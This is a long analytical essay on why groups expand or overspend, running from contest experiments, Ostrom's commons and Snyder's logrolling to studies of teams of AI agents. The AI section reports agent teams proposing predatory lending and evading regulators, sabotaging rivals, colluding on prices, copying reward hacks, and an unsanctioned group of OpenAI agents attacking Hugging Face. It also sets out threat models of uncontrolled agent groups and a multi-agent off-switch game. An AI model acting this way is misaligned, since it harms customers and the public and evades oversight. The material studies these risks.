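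Sheremeta suggests that people may overspend because they enjoy winning, make mistakes or want to earn more than their rivals. They also overspend in contests between individuals, where they spent a median of 72% more than predicted across thirty experiments. In groups, loyalty to other members probably adds to the overspending. Hostility towards outsiders may also contribute, but the evidence is mixed.

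The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. When researchers paid people to pick oranges in an orchard, a bonus for the more productive team raised output by 35%. But the stakes in these experiments were small, and laboratory subjects have usually agreed to play a game whose whole point is to compete, so the results don't establish that countries spend five times too much on war.

The decision rule may matter as well. In Sheremeta and Zhang's *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, pairs of people who discussed a contest and submitted one joint bid bid 25% less than individuals did. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, each member chose a contribution separately, so nobody had to persuade a partner that a high bid made sense. In other experiments that Sheremeta reviews, however, conversation within each group made the conflict more expensive, while conversation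 between the rival groups reduced it. Leaders also affected the outcome, and those who profited from their members' effort got the most effort out of them.

### Guards and small fines

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied how real communities deal with free-riding when they share pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals. She compared communities that had managed such common-pool resources for generations with others that had failed. The successful ones usually had monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.

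With good rules, monitoring can take little effort. In parts of eastern Spain, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. The next farmer is already waiting, and so has a reason to notice if the one before takes too long. Some communities also let guards keep part of the fines they collect, which gives the guards a selective incentive to do their job.

A light first penalty is useful because even honest members break rules in a bad year. In some Japanese villages, guards could demand sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules of the common land, while persistent offenders risked losing access to the land. The small penalty reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying it.

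Groups also have to pay for monitoring, so members can free-ride on it. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard community forests, found that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. Small villages may have too few people to pay for guards, and large ones may have more trouble collecting everyone's share.

A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás found good support for most of Ostrom's principles. But communities whose members already trust each other may find it easier to set up monitoring, so copying their rules might not produce the same results elsewhere.

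### When restraint is what the group needs

Most of Ostrom's communities needed their members to hold back, and a composite agent may need its members to do the same when dealing with outsiders. Suppose there is no lawsuit, but each of the five farms could quietly pump water that belongs to the next valley. Pumping earns a farm 6, but the neighbours retaliate by blocking a road that all five farms use, which costs every farm 2 for each farm that pumps. A single farm therefore gains 4 by pumping, whatever the others do. If all five pump, each earns 6 and loses 10, so every farm is worse off by 4, and together they have taken more from outsiders than they would have chosen to as a group.

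When members of a group share the cost of a conflict, they face the same problem as when they overspend from a shared fund. The British Empire faced a version of this in North America. In 1763 the government forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly to avoid expensive wars with the Native nations who lived there. Settlers and land speculators stood to gain from crossing the line, while the cost of defending the frontier fell largely on others. Many settlers crossed anyway, and the government lacked the troops to stop them.

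Free-riding therefore weakens expansion that needs contributions from many members, such as a lawsuit or a joint army, but encourages expansion that one member can start alone and others then have to contribute to. Better enforcement can either promote or restrain expansion. Groups in Abbink and colleagues' experiment used punishment to make their members fight harder, while Ostrom's irrigators used fines to make theirs take less water.

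## Do governments that share power expand abroad less?

A member of a government has little reason to hold back from starting a conflict abroad if the other members will bear the losses. But if the others can refuse consent, sharing power should make a state more cautious. Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2018), in *Reassessing the Democratic Peace*, describe this as one of the main explanations of why democracies rarely fight each other. Legislatures and courts slow leaders down, so someone is more likely to consider the losses a war would bring. The political scientist Choi similarly uses Tsebelis's theory to argue that having many veto players prevents rash decisions to fight.

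The political scientist Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), explains how sharing power could lead a state to expand more. Groups that each want a different kind of expansion may support one another's plans, until the state has more enemies than any of them wanted. This trading of support, called logrolling, can also inflate a shared budget.

### How trades between narrow interests lead to overexpansion

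Suppose a country has ten equal-sized groups that pay equal taxes. The army wants a province in the east, the navy wants an island base, and the steelmakers want a railway through a weak neighbour's territory. Each project is worth 30 to the group that wants it and costs 50, or 5 per group. The army would therefore gain 25 from its province if all ten groups split the cost.

No group can do this alone, so the three form a coalition and support each other's projects. Each gets 30 and pays 15, for a gain of 15, while the other seven groups lose 15 each.

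Now suppose that the three projects together frighten the country's rivals into an alliance, and the extra defence costs 200, or 20 per group. The army, the navy and the steelmakers then lose 5 each. The army still won't give up its province, because it would then lose 10, paying for the other two projects and getting nothing. The navy and the steelmakers would each be 25 better off if it did, so they could easily compensate it. But each would rather the other paid, and the army may doubt that they will keep paying once the province is gone.

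The coalition also has to persuade everyone else to pay for expansion. Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of student notes on the book, lists the arguments that Snyder calls myths. Politicians claim that each conquest makes the next one easier and each loss leads to more losses, that whoever attacks first has a large advantage, and that threats will make rivals give in or change sides. In Snyder's view, expansion eventually makes further conquest harder because it drives other states together. The best conquests also run out, and a larger territory costs more to govern.

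These myths hold the coalition together by presenting its members' separate interests as one national interest. They can also outlast the reasons for inventing them, because officers and voters who grew up with the myths may sincerely believe them. A leader who wants to retreat then has to argue against the government's own propaganda.

Snyder puts more weight on how narrow the members' interests are than on the number of members. Suppose three parties govern a country, each representing a third of the population. Each party wants one of the projects, which is still worth 30 to its voters, but those voters now pay a third of every bill. If all three projects go ahead, each party's voters get 30 and pay 50. The parties therefore have good reason to reject the package even before any rivals unite, whereas the army, the navy and the steelmakers would have accepted it.

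Snyder expects democracies to overexpand less because they spread power among more interests. He also expects restraint from a ruler who controls the whole state and can't shift the burden of expansion onto anyone else, though if such a ruler misjudges the odds, nobody can stop them.

### Five great powers

Snyder compared his theory with two others in case studies of five industrial powers. Realists hold that expansion may be costly but staying put can be more dangerous. Snyder replies that this conflicts with their own claim that other states band together against an aggressor. The other theory attributes expansion to misperception, as when leaders who had early success with conquest keep repeating it. Snyder thinks leaders usually choose the historical lessons that suit them.

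Germany before the First World War is his clearest case. Eastern landowners wanted grain tariffs, which hurt Russian exporters. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army planned to win a war quickly by attacking France through Belgium. None of these groups needed bad relations with Russia, Britain and France all at once, but their combined programme produced them.

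In Japan between the wars, the army wanted to expand on the Asian mainland and prepare for war with the Soviet Union, while the navy wanted to expand south towards the oil of Southeast Asia. In 1936 the government settled the dispute by approving both plans. By the end of 1941, Japan was fighting China, the United States and Britain.

Victorian Britain had industrialized earlier and more gradually, so influence was spread among many groups that wanted trade and low taxes. Lord Palmerston used an assertive foreign policy in the 1850s to hold together a divided majority, and the empire became enormous. But Snyder argues that Britain usually pulled back when expansion became too expensive.

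Stalin dominated the Soviet state and, in Snyder's account, was fairly cautious when he met firm resistance after the Second World War. Nikita Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev depended more on the military, heavy industry and the party's ideologues. Brezhnev tried to improve relations with the West, but he also built up weapons and supported revolutions abroad, which helped to ruin those relations.

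In the United States after 1945, some politicians cared mainly about defending Europe and others about Asia. A commitment to contain communism everywhere satisfied both groups and helped lead to the Vietnam War. Snyder considers this a milder case of overexpansion than Germany's or Japan's because public debate eventually forced a retreat.

Power was most concentrated in Germany and Japan, where overexpansion was worst. Snyder attributes this to late and rapid industrialization, which left large firms, landowners and the armed forces with much of the power and gave each a narrow interest to protect.

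### Doubts about the cases

Five countries can differ in many ways besides the structure of their coalitions. Germany had strong neighbours on two sides, while Britain was an island with the world's largest navy, so geography might explain much of the difference between them. The change from Stalin to Brezhnev is a better comparison because it concerns one country. But the Soviet Union was also much stronger under Brezhnev, which gave it more opportunities to intervene abroad.

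Hindsight is another problem. Suppose two governments each start a war with an even chance of success, and only one wins. The loser may seem to have believed its own myths and the winner to have planned shrewdly, although both took the same risk. To avoid this mistake, a historian has to judge what leaders could have known at the time, and the historian's preferred theory can influence that judgment. Logrolling is also easy to find afterwards, because nearly every government contains groups that want different things. Ganghof made a similar complaint about researchers who look for vetoes only after they know the outcome.

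Snyder claims that states more often expand too much than too little. Wikisum's anonymous note-taker would like to see a test of this, which would be hard to design because missed opportunities leave little evidence. The political scientist Fareed Zakaria raised a related objection in 1992, that Snyder assumes the international system normally rewards moderation and so treats any greater ambition as a fault that domestic politics must explain. If expansion sometimes benefits states, some of the expansion he attributes to coalitions may need no special explanation.

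### Which checks go with fewer conflicts

Statistical studies cover many more countries, but they measure institutions rather than the trades between interests that Snyder describes. Hegre and colleagues studied 173 countries from 1900 to 2010, using about 540,000 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year. They looked for the start of disputes in which states threatened or used force and at least one person died.

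Hegre and colleagues compared five possible restraints on leaders: elections, the legislature, the courts, free media and an active civil society, such as trade unions, churches and campaign groups. Taken one at a time, each was associated with fewer fatal disputes between countries that both scored highly on it. When they included all five together, elections no longer had a clear effect and the media lost most of theirs. Civil society kept the most of its effect, and the legislature and the courts kept some, although the estimate for legislatures was only borderline significant.

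The choice of measure can change the predictions a great deal. The predicted risk of a fatal dispute with Britain in 2010 was equally high for North Korea and Myanmar when based on elections alone, but about twice as high for North Korea as for Myanmar when based on all five measures.

These results are about pairs of countries, so they don't show that checks make a state peaceful towards everyone. When the other country had no legislative checks, more checks at home were associated with a higher risk of a fatal dispute. The data also don't show which country started each dispute, so a restrained democracy may be the target of an unrestrained neighbour.

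The five measures also overlap heavily. In 2010 the correlation between any two was at least 0.77, which makes their effects hard to separate. If fair elections help protect courts and campaign groups, elections may matter more than they appear to. The study's published version, *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (2020), found that civil society and elections had a greater effect together. In *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory*, Honegger argues that the link between peace and formal checks is confounded, meaning that some other factor may account for it. He expects the link between peace and civil society to hold after allowing for whether countries have settled their borders.

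In *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017) examined who started 423 international crises between 1951 and 2006. They expected leaders to be restrained most by an opposition that can realistically replace the government. Such an opposition will look for mistakes and publicize them, so a leader avoids wars that would be hard to defend as right, necessary and winnable. A war against another democracy is especially hard to defend, because the target has an elected government, might have negotiated and will probably fight well.

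The relevant factor in this theory is the opposition's chance of gaining power, which can be high even when the opposition is currently weak. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed for decades, but their opponents were free to criticize them and finally replaced them in 1993. Russia under Vladimir Putin also has opposition parties in parliament, but they have had great difficulty criticizing foreign policy.

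The data support the theory fairly well. In simulated pairs of neighbours with a high risk of conflict, moving from low to high political competition reduced the chance of starting a crisis with a democracy by about 3 percentage points a year. For comparison, the average chance among all neighbours was 1.1%. Competition did not restrain governments similarly towards authoritarian states.

Formal constraints on the executive did not reduce the chance of starting a crisis with a democracy, and in the main simulation they slightly increased it. For example, since its 1941 war with Ecuador, Peru has started three conflicts while Ecuador was democratic. Political competition in Peru was relatively low all three times, but constraints on its executive were high in two of the cases, in 1981 and 1991.

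This seems to contradict what Hegre and colleagues found about legislatures and courts, but the two studies measured different things. Countries also score higher on Goldsmith and colleagues' index of constraints if succession is orderly, even in a hereditary monarchy, so the index only roughly measures whether anyone can stop a war. When Goldsmith and colleagues counted militarized disputes, which include lesser incidents, instead of crises, they found some possible support for a restraining effect. The evidence that formal checks restrain governments is therefore mixed, and the evidence that critics outside the government do so is somewhat stronger.

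### Coalition cabinets and their opponents

*Institutional Constraints, Political Opposition, and Interstate Dispute Escalation* (Prins and Sprecher, 1999) compares coalition governments with single-party ones, which neither of these studies does. It covers Western parliamentary democracies between 1946 and 1989. These democracies rarely took part in militarized disputes, and when they did, they were usually the targets of non-democracies. Coalitions were more likely than single-party governments to respond in kind, and especially to respond with actual force. Greater polarization within the government made a response less likely.

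This counts against the idea that coalition partners are too divided to act. But it is weak evidence for overexpansion, because a state that answers an attack isn't necessarily trying to expand.

Minnich (2004), in *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others*, studied which governments in 29 democracies started disputes between 1945 and 1992. He applied Birchfield and Crepaz's distinction between collective and competitive veto players to the use of force. Coalition partners who block a war put their own cabinet at risk, a risk that an opposition party doesn't face. Minnich therefore expected coalitions to start more disputes and governments facing a large opposition to start fewer.

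The simple rates fit this only in part:

| Type of cabinet | Observations | Started any dispute | Started a dispute using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 211 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority, without a coalition | 483 | 22% | 13% |
| Coalition | 581 | 19% | 15% |

Minority cabinets, which need votes from their opponents, were by far the least likely to start a dispute. Coalitions and other majority governments differed little. After allowing for alliances, trade, hostile neighbours and other influences, Minnich estimated that moving up the scale from minority to majority to coalition cabinets raised the chance of starting a dispute by 7 percentage points. Increasing the opposition's share of the legislature from 26% to 56% reduced that chance by 17 to 19 percentage points.

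The estimate for coalitions depends on putting all three types of cabinet on one scale, so the peaceful minority cabinets may account for much of it. A few active countries may also have a large influence on the estimate, since Britain and France were each five times as likely to start a dispute as Germany or Italy. A large, united opposition reduced disputes in parliamentary systems but increased them in democracies overall, which Minnich attributes mostly to presidential systems. His results are better evidence that a strong opposition restrains a parliamentary government than that coalitions are aggressive.

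Evidence on full-scale wars gives less support to theories based on constitutional design. A 2026 analysis of 59 wars between 1919 and 2020, involving 153 states, found that whether a state had a parliamentary, presidential or semi-presidential system had no statistically significant effect on its likelihood of starting a war, although parliamentary systems took part in wars most often and won most often. The analysis left out wealth and alliances, which could hide an effect or create a false one. Minnich had found that parliamentary democracies started more disputes, but most disputes never become wars.

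### Leaders who need few supporters

Selectorate theory focuses on who keeps a leader in office, rather than who can block the leader. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly all adult citizens, and the winning coalition may be close to half of the voters. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

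A leader with a small coalition can afford to pay supporters in private goods, such as money, jobs and land, that nobody else receives. For example, a leader with €100 million who needs only 100 supporters can give each of them €1 million. If the leader needs a million supporters, each would get only €100 and would probably prefer a public good that benefits everyone, such as safe roads or a reliable army.

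Supporters are most loyal when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large. If a challenger needs 100 supporters and can choose them from 10,000 people, someone who deserts the ruler may have only a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition.

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) applies this reasoning to war. Suppose the ruler could spend €20 million of the €100 million on extra troops, raising the chance of victory by 30 percentage points. If victory is worth €1,000 to every citizen, the extra troops are worth €300 to each of them. With a coalition of 100, each supporter would give up €200,000 to fund the troops, so the ruler would do better to keep paying the supporters. With a coalition of a million, each would give up only €20, so the ruler sends the troops.

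Leaders with large coalitions should therefore try harder to win once they are at war, which makes them unattractive targets. They are also more likely to lose office after a defeat, so they should start only wars they expect to win. Democracies would then rarely fight each other, because neither side wants to attack an opponent that will try so hard.

There is good evidence that leaders with large coalitions are more selective about which conflicts they enter. In data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993, they were less willing to fight when the odds of victory were not overwhelming. The odds made no such difference to leaders with small coalitions. Anderson and Souva (2010), in *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict*, also found robust support for this selectivity. But a selective leader may still be very willing to attack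 a weak country. And in tests by Goldsmith and colleagues, a larger winning coalition did not make leaders less likely to start crises with democracies.

The original theory also depended on some questionable modelling choices. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that without those choices, the theory no longer clearly predicts peace between democracies and no longer implies that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. Those leaders may instead offer club goods, which benefit a large group of supporters but not everyone.

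Schwarz (2022), in *Explaining patterns in the onset of interstate war*, corrects the model and combines it with a standard account of bargaining. War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Schwarz shows that competition for office can make a leader prefer a gamble to such a settlement. Suppose a leader needs a gain of 60 to stay in office. A settlement offers a certain 50, while a war offers an even chance of 80 or nothing. The war is worth only 40 on average, but it gives the leader a 50% chance of staying in office, and the settlement gives none.

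The corrected model predicts that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies can both be at peace, and that peace between democracies depends especially on economic development. It doesn't predict that democracies are peaceful in general. It also predicts that democratic leaders are more sensitive to pressure at home that might tempt them into a war, and that leaders in trouble will pick stronger opponents. Schwarz built the model to account for patterns that other researchers had already reported, so its fit with them is only modest support.

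Elections can restrain only leaders who hope to be re-elected. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi therefore expect democracies with term limits to be more prone to conflict. But a legislature can refuse to fund a war whether or not the president can run again.

A small coalition can restrain a leader too, depending on who belongs to it. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictators whom a group of elites can remove with those who have little to fear from their colleagues. She found that authoritarian governments with a powerful civilian elite, such as a party leadership, started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did, while personal dictatorships and military juntas started more. The members of a junta can also remove their leader, but officers tend to see force as a normal and effective way to settle disputes, so they may object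 less to using it.

### Who can refuse, and what they can refuse

In the example of the ten groups, the army, the navy and the steelmakers could each have a veto and still approve all three projects, because any of them that blocked a partner's project would lose its own. If the seven outsiders had a veto, they would refuse the package. The three winners couldn't compensate them for their losses, since the winners gain 45 in total and the outsiders lose 105.

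A coalition therefore tends to restrain its members when those who can refuse a war also bear its costs and are not seeking support for a conquest of their own in return. This would help explain why a strong opposition and an active civil society seem to restrain leaders more reliably than partners inside the government do. However, none of the statistical studies tests this explanation directly, because none measures what partners promised each other.

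A veto also does little to limit expansion if a member of the government can act without the others' approval. In 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to seize the region, without approval from the cabinet in Tokyo. The cabinet didn't order them back. From 1936 the army and the navy could also bring down any cabinet by refusing to supply a minister, while the civilians had no effective veto over the military.

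By then the army was using its veto to keep what it had already taken. In October 1941 the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to offer to withdraw troops from China to avoid a war with the United States. The army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused. Konoe resigned, Tojo replaced him, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than two months later.

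## What have teams of AI agents done so far?

Researchers can now study composite agents made of software. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that pursues a goal by taking actions like writing code or sending messages. Researchers can give the same task to a single agent and to a team many times, and see what difference the team makes. Historians can't do this with Japan's cabinet, because they can't rerun its decisions with a single ruler in charge.

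### Better for the client, worse for others

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on twelve tasks in which a business could gain by harming people. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results come from the company's model Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as managers, specialists and interns at a consultancy. They all ran on the same model but had different instructions, and they emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. Each scenario resembled a case in which a US federal agency penalized a real company. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis,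 a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

In one scenario, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent recognized that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in poor areas, offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and keeping regulators from looking too closely. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

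On average across the twelve tasks, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. For the consultancy, a language model graded ethics using the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. About a fifth of this difference arose because single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher.

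Teams refused less often because a refusal by one member didn't bind the others. When some agents wouldn't work on a proposal, the rest stopped emailing them and finished it. If each of five agents independently had a 20% chance of refusing, a team in which every agent had a veto would turn down the task 67% of the time. A team that went ahead whenever at least one agent was willing would turn it down about once in 3,000 times.

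These results show that a team can be more willing than its members to make money at other people's expense. The money would go to the client, though, so the results don't show that the team wants power.

### Narrow jobs and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why the teams behaved worse, and found two main reasons. The first was that managers split the work into narrow jobs and often left the ethical limits out of the instructions. An agent responsible for financial projections worked only on those and didn't consider whom the plan would hurt, whereas an agent working alone could see the whole problem. Cyert and March described human firms that handle conflicting goals by attending to one at a time, but these teams often seem to have dropped one goal altogether.

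In the news task, software built by single agents usually combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines written entirely in capitals. Software built by teams almost always relied on the predictions alone.

The second reason was that objections didn't reach the final product. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then dropped the senders from later emails. In the software team, reviewers were too deferential. One agent had written a fairly balanced way to rank articles but still approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation. Adding reviews did not close the gap in ethics scores.

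Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related failure in tasks that didn't involve ethics. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent knew something the others didn't. With most models, the group chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts almost always did. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached about 85%. So a member's objection can get lost even when nobody has a reason to suppress it, though better models seem to help.

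Shen and colleagues also tested 90 randomly chosen consultancies with 3 to 16 agents. Whether a team was flat or hierarchical made little difference. The number of members instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. The variations covered size, roles and who could contact whom, but not a right to block a proposal.

### Models that behaved better in teams

The difference between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on most tasks when Shen and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent:

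| Task | Teams' ethics deficit with Opus 4.1 (0–1 scale) | Teams' ethics deficit with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, ten scenarios | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy, single agents behaved about as well with either model, so upgrading the model mainly improved the teams' behavior. The teams' business advantage also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062. In the news task, the upgrade improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them remained the same.

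Teams of OpenAI's GPT models weren't reliably worse than single agents. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both settings. When Shen and colleagues graded GPT models by OpenAI's own published principles instead of Anthropic's, they found a gap in only some scenarios, including the bank loans. GPT-5-mini often didn't follow the instructions for working in a team, such as how to format an email.

The tendency therefore depends on the model, and the older results may not apply to current models. The comparison still shows that how a model behaves on its own doesn't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

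### Three agents and one program

The agents in Shen and colleagues' teams shared a goal. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Only one version could be in use at a time, so the copies were competing for internal power, and there was no rule for deciding which should win.

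All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one agent won by locking the others out. Some conflicts ended when all but one agent gave up, and others ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to decide.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or didn't end within the four hours allowed. The more capable model was not always peaceful, though. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked out its rivals, then later reversed this and negotiated.

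Several groups of Mythos 5 agents came up with the idea of holding a contest and agreed to adopt whichever version performed best. In one group, the agent assigned the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Like Tsebelis's agenda setter, it chose the proposal it liked best among those the others would accept. The losers gave up the program gracefully, even though this meant abandoning what their users had asked for. These contests are the closest thing to an internal bargaining rule in any of the experiments described here.

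### Price-fixing and crowded queues

Agents can also cooperate against outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and told each to maximize its own profit. Competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

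Suppose four sellers share 100 customers and together raise the price from 11 to 15. They take an extra 400 from their customers, or 100 per seller. This is a small gain in external power, though nobody voted for it and any seller could have undercut the others. The agents needed no special desire for power, because they were following their instructions.

Training can affect this behaviour. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude models ran competing vending businesses. Some of them lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training them on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. It left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

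Agents that don't coordinate can do badly in the same way as the farm's owners with their shared account. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each tried to improve its own chances by sending repeated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A bigger team doesn't necessarily achieve more for its size. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the team processed about four times as much text and could look in more places. Roughly half of the flaws it found were in parts of the software that the separate agents had not searched. Anthropic considers the two methods comparably efficient in the areas both searched.

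Teams of 10 to 80 agents did worse when they had to build a computer game together. Older models produced many conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Most newer models avoided conflict by hardly editing each other's work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how a team comes to do something its instructions forbid. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents. In each experiment, agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code contained an error, so every correct solution failed. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the error, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

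Agents in a team could see what their teammates had submitted and, usually, whether the system had accepted it. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
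| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect of an accepted cheat also varied between models. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. With gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found the opposite ranking in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

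Agents probably copied the cheat both because its acceptance seemed to give them permission and because it showed them code that worked. When single agents were simply told that the system accepts code that passes the tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither this sentence nor any earlier work. But many agents also copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

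Honest agents could prevent much of the cheating if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not labelled, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over to a new problem more easily in a smaller experiment, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with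 only the first one's notes.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Cheating on a test also isn't a gain in power. But the spread is similar to what happened with the farms that pumped their neighbours' water, because in both cases one member could start without a group decision.

### Do unsanctioned groups become more ambitious?

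According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other in July 2026, though they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the system scoring their test worked.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that such unsanctioned groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He says the core of his argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen about the risk of an indirect takeover by groups of agents. He describes three processes: formation, drift and selection.

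An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and look for partners. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals, and half of these get stuck, compared with 2% of the others. Then 50 ambitious agents and 18 modest ones look for partners, so ambitious agents make up 74% of those seeking help, though they are only 10% of all agents.

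But agents also get stuck for other reasons. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. If 20% of the modest agents get stuck instead of 2%, ambitious agents make up only 22% of those seeking help. Anderson expects modest agents to need less help as models improve, but a better model still can't complete an impossible task. Ambitious agents also need willing partners. The OpenAI agents had an obvious common interest in passing their tests, but an agent with an unusual, ambitious goal might find few others that share it.

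Drift happens inside a group. If members sometimes pick up new goals, those with ambitious goals have more reason to win the others over, so such goals may spread. Anderson calls this step more speculative. He doesn't know whether ambitious goals spread better than modest ones when agents promote both equally hard. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. Vaid's results support the idea that behaviour can spread quickly, but the behaviour was a shortcut on a test and often didn't last beyond the task.

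Selection happens when a company shuts groups down, on purpose or by accident. Anderson expects the survivors to be more secretive and persistent, and therefore more ambitious. But secretive, persistent groups aren't necessarily ambitious, because a group can be very persistent about something small. Ambitious groups may also be easier to find. Suppose there are 100 ambitious groups and 100 modest ones, and each month the company finds and shuts down half of the ambitious groups but only a tenth of the modest ones. After three months, 12 or 13 ambitious groups and 73 modest ones remain.

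Anderson concedes that the OpenAI incident is mixed evidence. The agents mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, and they restored contact after OpenAI had unknowingly cut it off, which fits his claims about formation and persistence. But the group kept to its unambitious goal of doing well on the test. He expects the three processes to become stronger as models improve, but this incident can't confirm that.

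Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other during the incident partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents. If so, a group could grow large because its members are obedient, even if none of them is ambitious.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

A group may be hard to stop even if each of its members would accept correction. Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 for its owner and a 40% chance of losing 10. Its expected gain is 2 if it acts at once and 6 if it waits for an owner who reliably stops bad plans, so it has good reason to wait.

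Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that this reasoning can fail when there are two agents. In their example, two rival countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Each system can act at once, wait for approval or shut down. One system's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other acts | The other waits | The other shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
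| It acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| It shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

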